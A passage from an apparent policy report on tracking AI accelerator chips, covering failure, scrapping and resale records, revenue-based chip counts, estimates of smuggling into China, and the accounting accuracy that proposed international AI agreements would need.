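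A bank in Jakarta might accept a location check, since it reveals little about the bank and could make the chips easier to buy. A defense ministry has more to lose, and its data center may not be connected to the internet. The Act would let such sites use audits or certification by an American company, though a ministry might find those even less acceptable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private version of the check, in which the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures the delay, and later proves only that it is in a permitted area. The inspector would then have to trust the chip's measurement, which makes protecting the chip from physical tampering even more important.

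## Failures, returns, resale and chips sold before the records began

A chip that doesn't answer a location check usually has an innocent explanation. It may be on a truck, in a warehouse waiting for electricity, or on a repair bench. Each of these situations should leave a record, and someone who has sold a chip illegally can forge that record to explain why the chip is gone:

| Where the chip is | Record that should exist | False entry that would hide a diversion |
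|---|---|---|
| In transit | Seller's shipping note, then the buyer's receipt | A shipment that stays "in transit" forever |
| In storage, waiting for power | Warehouse receipt with chip numbers | Crates that are empty or hold replicas |
| Kept as a spare | Spare-parts list with a shelf location | Sold chips listed as spares |
| Returned under warranty | Vendor's receipt for the failed part and the number of its replacement | A working chip listed as returned |
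| Scrapped | Recycler's certificate of destruction | A working chip sold under a false certificate |
| Resold | Reports from both seller and buyer | A sale to a shell company |
| Owned by a bankrupt company | Liquidator's list of assets and sales | Chips removed before the liquidator arrives |

### Chips in transit and in storage

If a company receives 30,000 chips a quarter and each shipment takes two weeks, about 4,600 chips are in transit on any given day. A distributor could hide 500 diverted chips among them until someone asks when they will arrive. A simple remedy is to count chips as missing if the buyer hasn't confirmed delivery after, say, 30 days, and to make the seller find them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter rules. Its draft treaty would require 14 days' notice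 of any transfer and approval from an international technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move.

A time limit on storage doesn't work, because an honest owner may have to wait years to install its chips. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", a remark quoted by the investor Tunguz. Nadella blamed a shortage of buildings with power and didn't say how many chips were affected. In Santa Clara, California, the developer Digital Realty applied to build a data center in 2019 and still had an empty shell six years later because the local utility wasn't ready to supply electricity, Fortune (2025) reported. A vacant 48-megawatt project nearby could run at most about 38,000 H100s, and a tenant that had bought them early would have a legitimate reason to keep them all in storage.

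To check stored chips, an inspector has to go to the warehouse, switch on a few at random to rule out replicas, and put numbered seals on the crates. If a seal is unbroken on the next visit, the inspector doesn't have to open that crate again.

Some chips are never sold. Epoch AI reports that Intel wrote off $361 million of inventory related to its Gaudi AI chips in mid-2025, and that AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of that year after US export controls hit the MI308, its chip for China. A write-off lowers the value of stock in a company's financial accounts, and depreciation does so gradually, but the chips may still be in storage and in working order. Chip accounting has to ignore both and remove a chip from the records only when there is proof that it left the holder's inventory or no longer exists.

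### How often chips fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Epoch AI counts 268 of them as GPU-related, which works out to one failure per chip every nine years, or about 11 percent of the chips a year. An older study of 18,688 Nvidia chips in the Titan supercomputer found one failure per chip every 2.9 years, about three times Meta's rate.

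Both figures count failures that interrupt work, and the chip often runs again after a restart or a repair. In production clusters at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, 38.9 percent of failures were memory errors and 6.6 percent were slow connections between the chip and the rest of the server. The types of failure vary between clusters. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found that the chips' memory on the American supercomputer Delta was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of their hardware.

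Chip makers don't normally publish how many AI chips customers return, so any estimate of the share that fail permanently is a guess. It should be below Meta's 11 percent, because a failed chip often runs again. A few percent a year is a reasonable assumption.

Failures also explain why owners keep more chips than they need. Cui estimated that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover GPU failures. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cluster of 128 used Nvidia V100s for a year. They kept 10 percent extra even after testing the chips and rejecting weak ones. An owner who needs 100,000 working chips might therefore hold 5,000 to 20,000 more. These spares are harmless if the spare-parts list gives each chip's number and location, because an inspector can then include them in the random sample.

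### A fleet of 100,000 chips

A company with 100,000 H100s, 3 percent of which fail each year, would remove 3,000 chips from its books annually, equal to 375 eight-chip servers. Used H100s cost about $18,500 each in March 2026, according to Cao and colleagues, so 3,000 working ones would be worth about $55 million. If the only evidence of scrapping is the company's own log, the diversion of up to 3,000 chips a year could go undetected.

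Inspectors could detect smaller numbers of false failure reports if they knew the true failure rate. If the rate were exactly 3 percent, the number of chips that die each year would have a standard deviation of about 54, and under the 3.29σ rule an inspector could reliably detect about 180 false entries. But nobody knows the rate that precisely, and it probably depends on the chips' age, cooling and workload. A company whose chips die at 1 percent a year could report 3 percent, sell the 2,000 working chips it had listed as dead, and pass off the extra failures as bad luck.

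Far more chips are retired than fail. Cao and colleagues put the typical time from shipment to decommissioning at about three years, in line with warranties, while *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) gives 5 to 7 years for supercomputers. With those lifetimes, the company would retire 14,000 to 33,000 chips a year, nearly all of them in working order. If it is allowed to record them as scrapped without proof, the number of chips that could go missing unnoticed grows roughly five- to elevenfold.

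### Proving that a chip is gone

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken, surplus or retired chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may destroy a chip without oversight. The company would therefore have to keep the 3,000 dead chips, list them in its book inventory and show them to inspectors on request. If someone sold a chip and recorded it as scrapped, the count would fall short of the books, as it would for any other missing chip.

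For chips under warranty, the vendor can do much of the checking. Before it sends a replacement, it compares the returned part's number with the register. Vendors already have a reason to do this, since a customer who returned the wrong part would be getting a free chip. The vendor then reports both numbers, so that the returned chip's entry is closed and one is opened for the replacement. An owner who lists a chip as returned would need a matching entry from the vendor.

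When a chip fails out of warranty, someone needs to witness its destruction. The company could collect its dead chips and have an inspector come once a quarter to read 750 serial numbers and watch the chips being shredded. At a minute per chip, reading the numbers would take about a day and a half. This is a small burden for the owner, but an agency with few inspectors would have to visit every large owner four times a year, or else authorize recyclers and check them at random.

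Dead chips are also the easiest to fake. The strongest on-site tests, a signed response and a timed workload, need a working chip, so they can't distinguish a dead chip from a replica. A smuggler could sell 100 working chips and hand over 100 replicas with the right markings for shredding. To prevent this, the inspector can send a few chips, chosen at random, to a laboratory that opens the packages and checks that the dies are genuine. Many failed chips can still report their number through the test port, so a batch in which none responds would be suspicious.

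Broken chips have some value to people who can repair them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy them at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody fixes them and runs them in a secret data center.

### Used chips and bankrupt owners

Both sides should report a resale, like any other transfer, but this is hard to enforce for old chips because few sellers will file a government form for a $60 part. The V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 and $60 in bulk in March 2026. The A100 fell from $12,000 to $1,900. Cao and colleagues bought everything for their cluster second-hand for $32,000 in 2024, and estimate that it would have cost $22,000 in March 2026.

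Losing track of chips as old as the V100 may not matter much. By peak 16-bit speed, 128 V100s equal about 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, but they are much weaker on large models. Going by the speeds per dollar that Cao and colleagues report, their cluster ran a language model with 8 billion parameters about as fast as seven or eight H100s, but ran a 70-billion-parameter model more slowly than a single H100 working as part of an eight-chip server. The cluster also used far more electricity. A register could reasonably stop tracking individual resales of chips this old while still requiring anyone who assembles thousands of them to declare the site.

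Used H100s, by contrast, are still valuable. Nvidia shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centers in 2023, and on a three-year replacement cycle those would be reaching the used market about now.

A bankrupt company may be dissolved while it is still the recorded holder of its chips, and shell companies are often dissolved deliberately. The register should list the liquidator as the holder from the day of appointment, or the lender if one seizes the chips as collateral. The new holder should have to count the chips before selling any, and check the count against suppliers' records of what the company bought, because the directors may already have moved some.

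### The opening balance

All of this applies to chips registered at the factory, but millions of accelerators are already in use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and, on a slide, 6 million of the newer Blackwells, excluding China. The Blackwell figure counted two dies per chip, so it represents 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model, which starts from Nvidia's revenue, estimates 4.3 million of the older chips and 2.5 million Blackwells. Without access to Nvidia's sales records, even the total number of Blackwells is uncertain by about half a million.

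The opening balance is the weakest entry in the account because later entries never correct an error in it. If a company owns 10,000 chips on the first day and declares 9,000, every later balance can still add up without the undeclared 1,000. Some of the evidence for the opening balance therefore has to come from someone other than the owner.

Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, then compare them with what owners declare. They expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This method works well for big buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so declarations from those five would cover most of the total. The other 29 percent,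 nearly 6 million H100 equivalents, belongs to many owners, some of whom bought through several resellers.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips based on chip makers' records, with a low size threshold for registration because the registry would cost little. Owners could later send some chips back so that the maker could add monitoring hardware. Early registration is useful even for chips nobody plans to restrict, because a regulator can find them later if they turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

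Inspectors would then check the declarations, starting with the largest sites. Under the timetable in Scher and colleagues' appendix, authorities would monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100e on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, of 16 to 100 H100e, would take up to two years. But the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and register all covered clusters. Two years looks more realistic, because small clusters don't show up on satellite images or in electricity data, and inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and the owners' honesty.

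Governments can also pay owners to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest buying the chips outright, or letting owners keep them in a monitored data center with cheap electricity. Older chips would be cheap to buy. At the used prices above, 100,000 A100s would cost $190 million and 100,000 H100s about $1.85 billion, though announcing such a program would push prices up.

Money won't persuade owners who fear prosecution to register their chips. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. An amnesty would let the holders register a chip without explaining how they got it. Export enforcers would dislike this because it rewards the buyers and gives up leads on the sellers. A treaty inspector who mainly needs a complete count should accept it, perhaps with a deadline after which any unregistered chip is illegal, whatever its history.

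### Why new chips are easier to track

Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. The supply chain for new chips is narrow, he argues, while smuggled chips may have no formal records and governments may refuse to declare the chips in military data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also starts at the factories and would follow each new chip until it is installed in a controlled facility. Hidden data centers would then stop receiving new chips, which would make them easier to find. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett bases his plan on the draft treaty, so *The Closing Window* and the treaty are one line of argument.

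If governments announce a start date for tracking, anyone who wants untracked chips will buy them before then. Barnett expects that some countries might stockpile, and Megaspeed's rush to buy before the May 2025 permit deadline shows how quickly a company can do it. Vendors should therefore start recording the identifying number of every chip they sell well before any register opens.

Waiting also makes each old chip matter less, at least while the industry keeps growing. Epoch AI estimated how much of the computing power in Nvidia's data center chips each generation supplied:

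| Generation | End of 2020 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | 74% | 12% | 2% |
| Ampere (A100) | 24% | 87% | 21% |
| Hopper (H100) | – | – | 77% |

Ampere's share fell by three quarters in two years, even though its total computing power rose slightly, because the computing power of newer chips grew much faster. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold each year, the chips that exist when a register opens will supply 38 percent of the total after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

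Those numbers are reassuring for an export enforcer but not for a treaty inspector. A treaty that limits AI development may also slow chip production, in which case the old chips would remain most of the stock. The amount of hidden computing power also matters to the inspector, however small its share. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and by Scher and colleagues' figures 1,000 H100s reach that in about 12 days. Those 1,000 chips would be 0.005 percent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

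Hidden chips wear out. Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of a year and a half, so about half of a hidden stock would have failed five years after manufacture and nine tenths after seven. The failure data behind that assumption include faults that didn't destroy the chip, so chips may last longer. The owner of a hidden stock can't return a failed chip to the vendor without revealing its serial number, and would have to find spare parts and repairs elsewhere. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that authorities monitor the repair trade as well as smugglers.

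## What outsiders can count without the books

Any census of existing chips would start from the vendors' sales records, which outsiders can't see. Outside researchers have instead used company revenue, customs statistics and news reports of smuggling. They can estimate roughly how many chips exist and who owns most of them, but the upper end of the best-known smuggling estimate is more than five times the lower end.

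### From revenue to chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports how much it earned from AI computing products. Epoch AI takes off a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, and divides each part by an estimated price. Here is a simplified version for the H100 and H200 in the twelve months to January 2025:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
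| Compute revenue | $102.3 billion |
| After taking off about 3 percent for software and cloud services | $99.2 billion |
| H20, about 13 percent of sales | −$12.9 billion |
| Blackwell | −$11.0 billion |
| Left for the H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion |
| Chips at $28,200 each | 2.7 million |

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. At $25,000, the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2024, the same revenue implies 3.0 million chips, and at $32,000 it implies 2.4 million. Nvidia also sells some chips already built into servers, so part of the revenue comes from other components. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38 percent more than its chips alone. This raises the average price per chip by much less than 38 percent, because companies such as Dell and Super Micro assemble most of the servers.

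Dividing the H20's $12.9 billion in sales by $12,200 a chip gives about 1.06 million chips, close to the 1 million that analysts cited by Reuters estimated for 2024. But Epoch AI based that price partly on the same Reuters report, so the match is weak evidence that the count is right.

The totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025 are a better test of Epoch AI's model. Its estimate was about 0.3 million chips above his total for the H100's generation and 0.46 million below his total for Blackwells. Huang also said that the older chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's figures imply about $126 billion. He may have rounded, and Epoch AI may have credited the H100 with revenue from server parts, Blackwells or the L40, a weaker chip that it leaves out.

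The Blackwell error alone is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Subtracting known purchases from estimated sales therefore can't show how many chips were smuggled.

Other designers publish less. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, then divides that by a chip price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's disclosure about one chip, Trainium2, and on the size of the data centers that use it. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

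Outsiders can also check against memory and packaging, as they can with a foundry's reported output. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how the group estimates the logic wafers, packaging and memory used in AI chips, so that the totals can be compared with supply. The comparison can catch a large error, but not one of a few percent.

### From chips to owners

Epoch AI assigns the chips to owners using analysts' estimates, companies' financial statements and capital spending, and its own study of large data centers. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the most, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of that is in TPUs, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The gap between the low and high estimates for these TPUs alone is twice the median estimate of all smuggled computing power.

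Epoch AI puts chips it can't assign to a named owner in a category called "Other". It calculates this category by subtraction, so a mistake about a named company's Nvidia chips affects "Other" too. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count caused by not properly subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The error had added about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent, to the world total. After the correction, the total matched the one in Epoch AI's separate sales database. Comparing the two totals is an easy way to find a double count, but it wouldn't reveal chips assigned to the wrong owner, because the total would stay the same.

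In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* reported, based on the ownership data, that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to named companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in the "China" category and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

These numbers are in H100 equivalents (H100e), although the paper calls them chips. ChinaTalk, working largely from Epoch AI's data, counts about 1.5 million H20s among China's legal purchases, which is already more than the paper's 1.12 million. Its figures for all the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that China acquired legally or made itself come to 1.16 million H100e, close to the paper's total, but about 3.2 million physical chips. An inspector who read the paper's total as a count of physical chips would therefore expect to find about a third of the actual number.

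Epoch AI changed its version of the split on April 30, when it added its estimate of smuggled chips to the ownership data. The paper's figure of 1.12 million H100e for China doesn't seem to include them. If the median estimate of 660,000 H100e comes entirely out of the 3.36 million held by other owners, China has about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the total, and the other owners have 2.7 million. China's share in Epoch AI's customs database is about 10 percent. The close match is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the customs database also covers Chinese-made chips, which the ownership data leave out.

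Outsiders can also learn who owns chips much more easily than where the chips are. Epoch AI built a catalog of large data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, these sites hold 15 percent of the 20.2 million H100e, or about 3 million. Satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. Coverage is thinner in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, advised treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

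### The same shipment in two countries' statistics

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' trade statistics, as an export in Malaysia's and an import in China's. Economists call comparing the two records "mirror statistics". Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz describes the $3.2 billion gap as "consistent with" smuggling, which is weaker than saying smuggling caused it.

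Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Smugglers have a reason to lie to Malaysian customs, especially since Malaysia began requiring export permits in July 2025, but buyers have much less reason to lie to Chinese customs because selling these chips is legal in China. In June 2026 Malaysian officers found 72 servers with AI chips, worth about $13 million, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reported that the papers described them as computer parts. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that in October officers stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, whose papers listed electric components. If either shipment had reached China, Malaysia would have recorded parts or no export at all, and China could have recorded servers.

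Several innocent causes would also produce a gap:

- **Origin and destination.** Import statistics usually credit goods to the country that made them, while export statistics name the place the exporter is shipping to. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore is then a Malaysian export to Singapore and a Chinese import from Malaysia. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.
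- **Transit.** Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not enter the export statistics at all.
- **Categories.** Two customs offices can put the same machine under different headings. The headings also cover ordinary servers without AI chips, which a Malaysian factory can legally sell to China.
- **Prices.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, which add a few percent. A broker's markup can add far more, since smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Halving China's $3.8 billion to remove such a markup still leaves three times what Malaysia recorded.

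Origin is probably the strongest of these explanations, and the timing doesn't rule it out. Super Micro's Johor plant began shipping at the end of 2024, just as the smuggling of newer chips was growing. Juniewicz could test the explanation by adding up all countries' reported exports to China, including those from Singapore and Hong Kong. If the missing servers appear in Singapore's export figures, someone declared them and shipped them through Singapore.

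Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled chips, it would cover only about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Epoch AI converts $1 billion of smuggled chips in mid-2025 into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, so the gap would come to about 77,000 chips, or 140,000 H100e. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade records equal 0.4 percent of the gap, but C4ADS counted only shipments whose papers mentioned the chips.

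Imports into Malaysia are a poorer guide. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government data showing that Malaysia imported $4.9 billion worth of GPUs in 2024 and $6.45 billion worth in the first four months of 2025. But Malaysia was also building data centers, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* suggests that companies were stockpiling before the May 2025 permit deadline. In the accounting equation, these imports are receipts for Malaysia as one balance area. Closing the account would still require counting the chips in Malaysia's data centers and warehouses.

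### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), also by Juniewicz, estimates smuggling from cases that reached the courts or the press. These cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, by the end of 2025. The alleged Super Micro scheme accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, leaving about 30,000 for all the others.

Epoch AI doesn't take the allegations at face value. It assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Super Micro case went to China, and that Megaspeed diverted anything from none to 50,000 chips. It then reduces the total by about 20 percent because some reports will be wrong, and divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks becomes public. Using the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

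| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro, 75 percent of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, 50 percent of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Total | 191,000 |
| After the 20 percent reduction | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25 percent | 612,000 |

The full model draws each input at random many thousands of times. Its median estimate is about 530,000, with a 90 percent range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

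Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI chose 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites rates of 25 and 33 percent. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals. Its range runs from 10 to 80 percent, although a note on the same page gives 60 percent as the upper end.

This one assumption can produce nearly all of Epoch AI's range. With everything else unchanged, a rate of 10 percent in the table gives a total of 1.5 million H100e, and a rate of 80 percent gives 191,000.

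The division also magnifies every mistake in the list of known cases, because each H100e that Epoch AI adds to the list raises the total by about 3.2. The list includes 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips, based on a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had cataloged equipment equal to about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. If so, and Megaspeed is removed from the list, the total falls from 612,000 to about 435,000.

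Other news points the opposite way. Grunewald also cites a report by The Information, based on two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. This is unproven, and it is unclear how many of these chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If the report is true, none of the chips overlap, and each is worth one H100e, the known cases rise from 153,000 to about 345,000 H100e after the usual 20 percent reduction. If the detection rate is still 25 percent, the estimated total more than doubles to 1.4 million. But these chips could also be part of the smuggling that Epoch AI had already assumed was hidden, in which case the total stays at 612,000 and the detection rate is 56 percent. We can't tell from the news alone which is right.

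### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of dealers in China who sell smuggled chips by the number each one sells in a year.

The evidence comes from reporters who looked for dealers. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25. The next month The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. CNAS used such reports to derive a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, which Epoch AI also uses. For 2025 it widened the range to between 20 and 200 because reporters published fewer counts that year.

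The number of chips per dealer is much less certain. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth in about three months of 2025. Epoch AI again follows CNAS and generally assumes between 204 and 12,000 chips a year per dealer. The geometric midpoints of the dealer and chip ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in 2024. Because some end users probably arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the estimate to about 145,000. A few very large dealers can push the true total well above that.

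A store that claims to have chips may have none, and one seller can run several stores. A chip that passes from one dealer to another would also count twice. Reporters can't find dealers who work only by referral, so the count misses them. These errors are separate from the detection rate, so a second method is useful.

The dealer method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two results, giving more weight to the diversion cases, and estimates 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

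The blended range starts at a higher number than either method's own range because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, the estimate averages random draws from the two models. When one draw is too low, the other often isn't, so averaging produces fewer extreme values. That is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated mistakes, but five of the cases appear in both lists, and the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times reported in China may include servers from the alleged Super Micro scheme. If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two methods at random for each draw, the range would have started between 180,000 and 230,000 and ended between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

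### How much the estimates borrow from one another

Two other groups have published totals. Grunewald and Fist, in the CNAS paper that also proposed a duty to report chip exports, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100e. The table gives the medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

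| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 (17,000–772,000) | CNAS's figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The medians are close for estimates of a hidden trade, and each group's median lies within the others' ranges. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes more Blackwells in 2025, about half of all the smuggled chips, and each Blackwell counts as about two and a half H100s.

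The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 dealer numbers and most of its sales-per-dealer figures from CNAS. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria commented on Epoch AI's report before publication. If CNAS had the wrong number of chips per dealer, all three totals would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the only large part that doesn't come from the CNAS model, and its total depends on the assumed detection rate.

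Borrowing figures can also introduce unit errors. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but CNAS had assumed that about a third of them were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the same chips to 103,000 H100e. Correcting this would lower ChinaTalk's total by about 8 percent, far less than its stated uncertainty.

Such estimates can also change quickly. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until the Super Micro charges became public in March 2026. Zakaria then raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose by 30 percent to 312,000. If the charges are true, the chips had already been in China for months, so the estimate changed only because outsiders learned about them.

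A separate calculation supports ChinaTalk's overall estimate. Zakaria added up the chips China could use, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and got about 2.8 million H100e. A colleague, Nick Corvino, estimated the computing power that Chinese AI models would need and got nearly the same number. They compared results only after finishing. But smuggled chips make up just 16 percent of Zakaria's total, and the estimate for rented chips alone runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. The smuggling figure could be twice as high or zero, and an ordinary error in the estimate for rented chips would hide the difference.

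Evidence from the models themselves doesn't give a chip count either. In November 2026, researchers reported signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026), but a developer could have rented those chips legally in another country.

People tend to leave out the uncertainty when they cite these estimates in policy debates. Tavenner, writing for a Georgetown University research center, cites an estimate suggesting that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but gives no range. It is unclear whether this figure is ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e or Epoch AI's 466,000 physical chips.

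More reporting would help least with the detection rate, because reporters can't count the cases they never hear about. Random inspections could measure it. If inspectors visited buyers at random, found ten that had diverted chips, and learned that investigators already knew about three, the estimated detection rate would be 30 percent. With only ten cases, though, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 7 to 65 percent, hardly narrower than Epoch AI's guess. If investigators already knew about 30 of 100 cases, it would run from about 21 to 40 percent.

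## How small the error must be

The accuracy that chip accounting needs depends on its purpose. An export enforcer checking whether smuggling is a large problem can accept an error that would make the same account useless to a treaty inspector looking for one secret cluster. Under the 3.29σ rule from nuclear accounting, the largest typical error, σ, that each can accept is the size of the diversion they need to detect divided by 3.29.

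Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. An account of the world's chips would reveal a loss of that size if its σ were no more than 200,000 H100e, or 1 percent of the 20 million sold by then. Revealing a single hidden cluster of 100,000 would require a σ of about 30,000, or 0.15 percent. The stock has grown since, and if it reaches 50 million by the end of 2026, detecting the same two amounts will require a σ of 0.4 percent and 0.06 percent of the stock, respectively.

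Keeping the error to even 1 percent is hard, because several lines of the account contribute to it. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four lines with a σ of 100,000 each give a total σ of 200,000. The four might be factory output, chips in transit to a data center, chips scrapped or broken, and chips in the racks. If installation takes three months, about 4 million H100e had been delivered but were not yet running at the end of 2025. A 5 percent error in that group alone would use up the whole 200,000.

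### What the proposed agreements would need

Most proposals for international agreements set their limits in computing operations. *How to Catch a GPU* covers eight proposals, four of which give numerical limits. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25. Two other 2025 plans for limiting advanced AI, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would prohibit runs above 10^27 and require a license for runs of 10^25 or more.

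An accountant needs these limits in chips. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works at half its peak 8-bit speed during training, or about 10^15 operations a second. They would also have countries update their chip registers every 90 days, so a natural question is how many hidden chips could complete a prohibited run between two updates:

| What the account has to reveal | H100e | Largest σ | Share of 20 million | Share of 50 million |
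|---|---|---|---|---|
| All smuggling into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 200,000 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Enough chips for 10^27 operations in 90 days | 130,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| One large hidden cluster | 100,000 | 30,000 | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| Enough chips for 10^25 operations in 90 days | 1,300 | 400 | 0.002% | 0.0008% |
| Enough chips for 10^24 operations in 90 days | 130 | 40 | 0.0002% | 0.00008% |

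A very good worldwide account might be accurate enough for the first three rows. Nobody will ever know the world's total to within 40 chips, so an agreement with a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 has to rely on identifiers and inspections at individual sites.

Miotti's and Aguirre's plans also limit the speed of a cluster, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively. Those limits equal about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed, or twice as many if they refer to 16-bit operations. The account would need a σ of about 1,500 for the first limit and 15,000 for the second.

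A cap on the number of chips a country may own would be easier to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the inspector would only have to know that the owner has declared all the large clusters, not what the chips are doing. If the cap were 2 million H100e and the parties regarded an excess of 10 percent as serious, σ could be as large as 61,000 H100e, or 3 percent of the cap.

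### Why the percentage has to shrink

An account that stays accurate to 1 percent gets worse at finding diverted chips every year, because 1 percent of a growing stock is a growing number. The table assumes a σ of 1 percent throughout and, after 2025, growth of about 2.6 times a year, the latest rate in Li's analysis:

| End of year | World stock (H100e) | Smallest diversion the account reliably reveals |
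|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 million | 230,000 |
| 2025 | 20 million | 660,000 |
| 2026 | 50 million | 1.6 million |
| 2027 | 130 million | 4.3 million |

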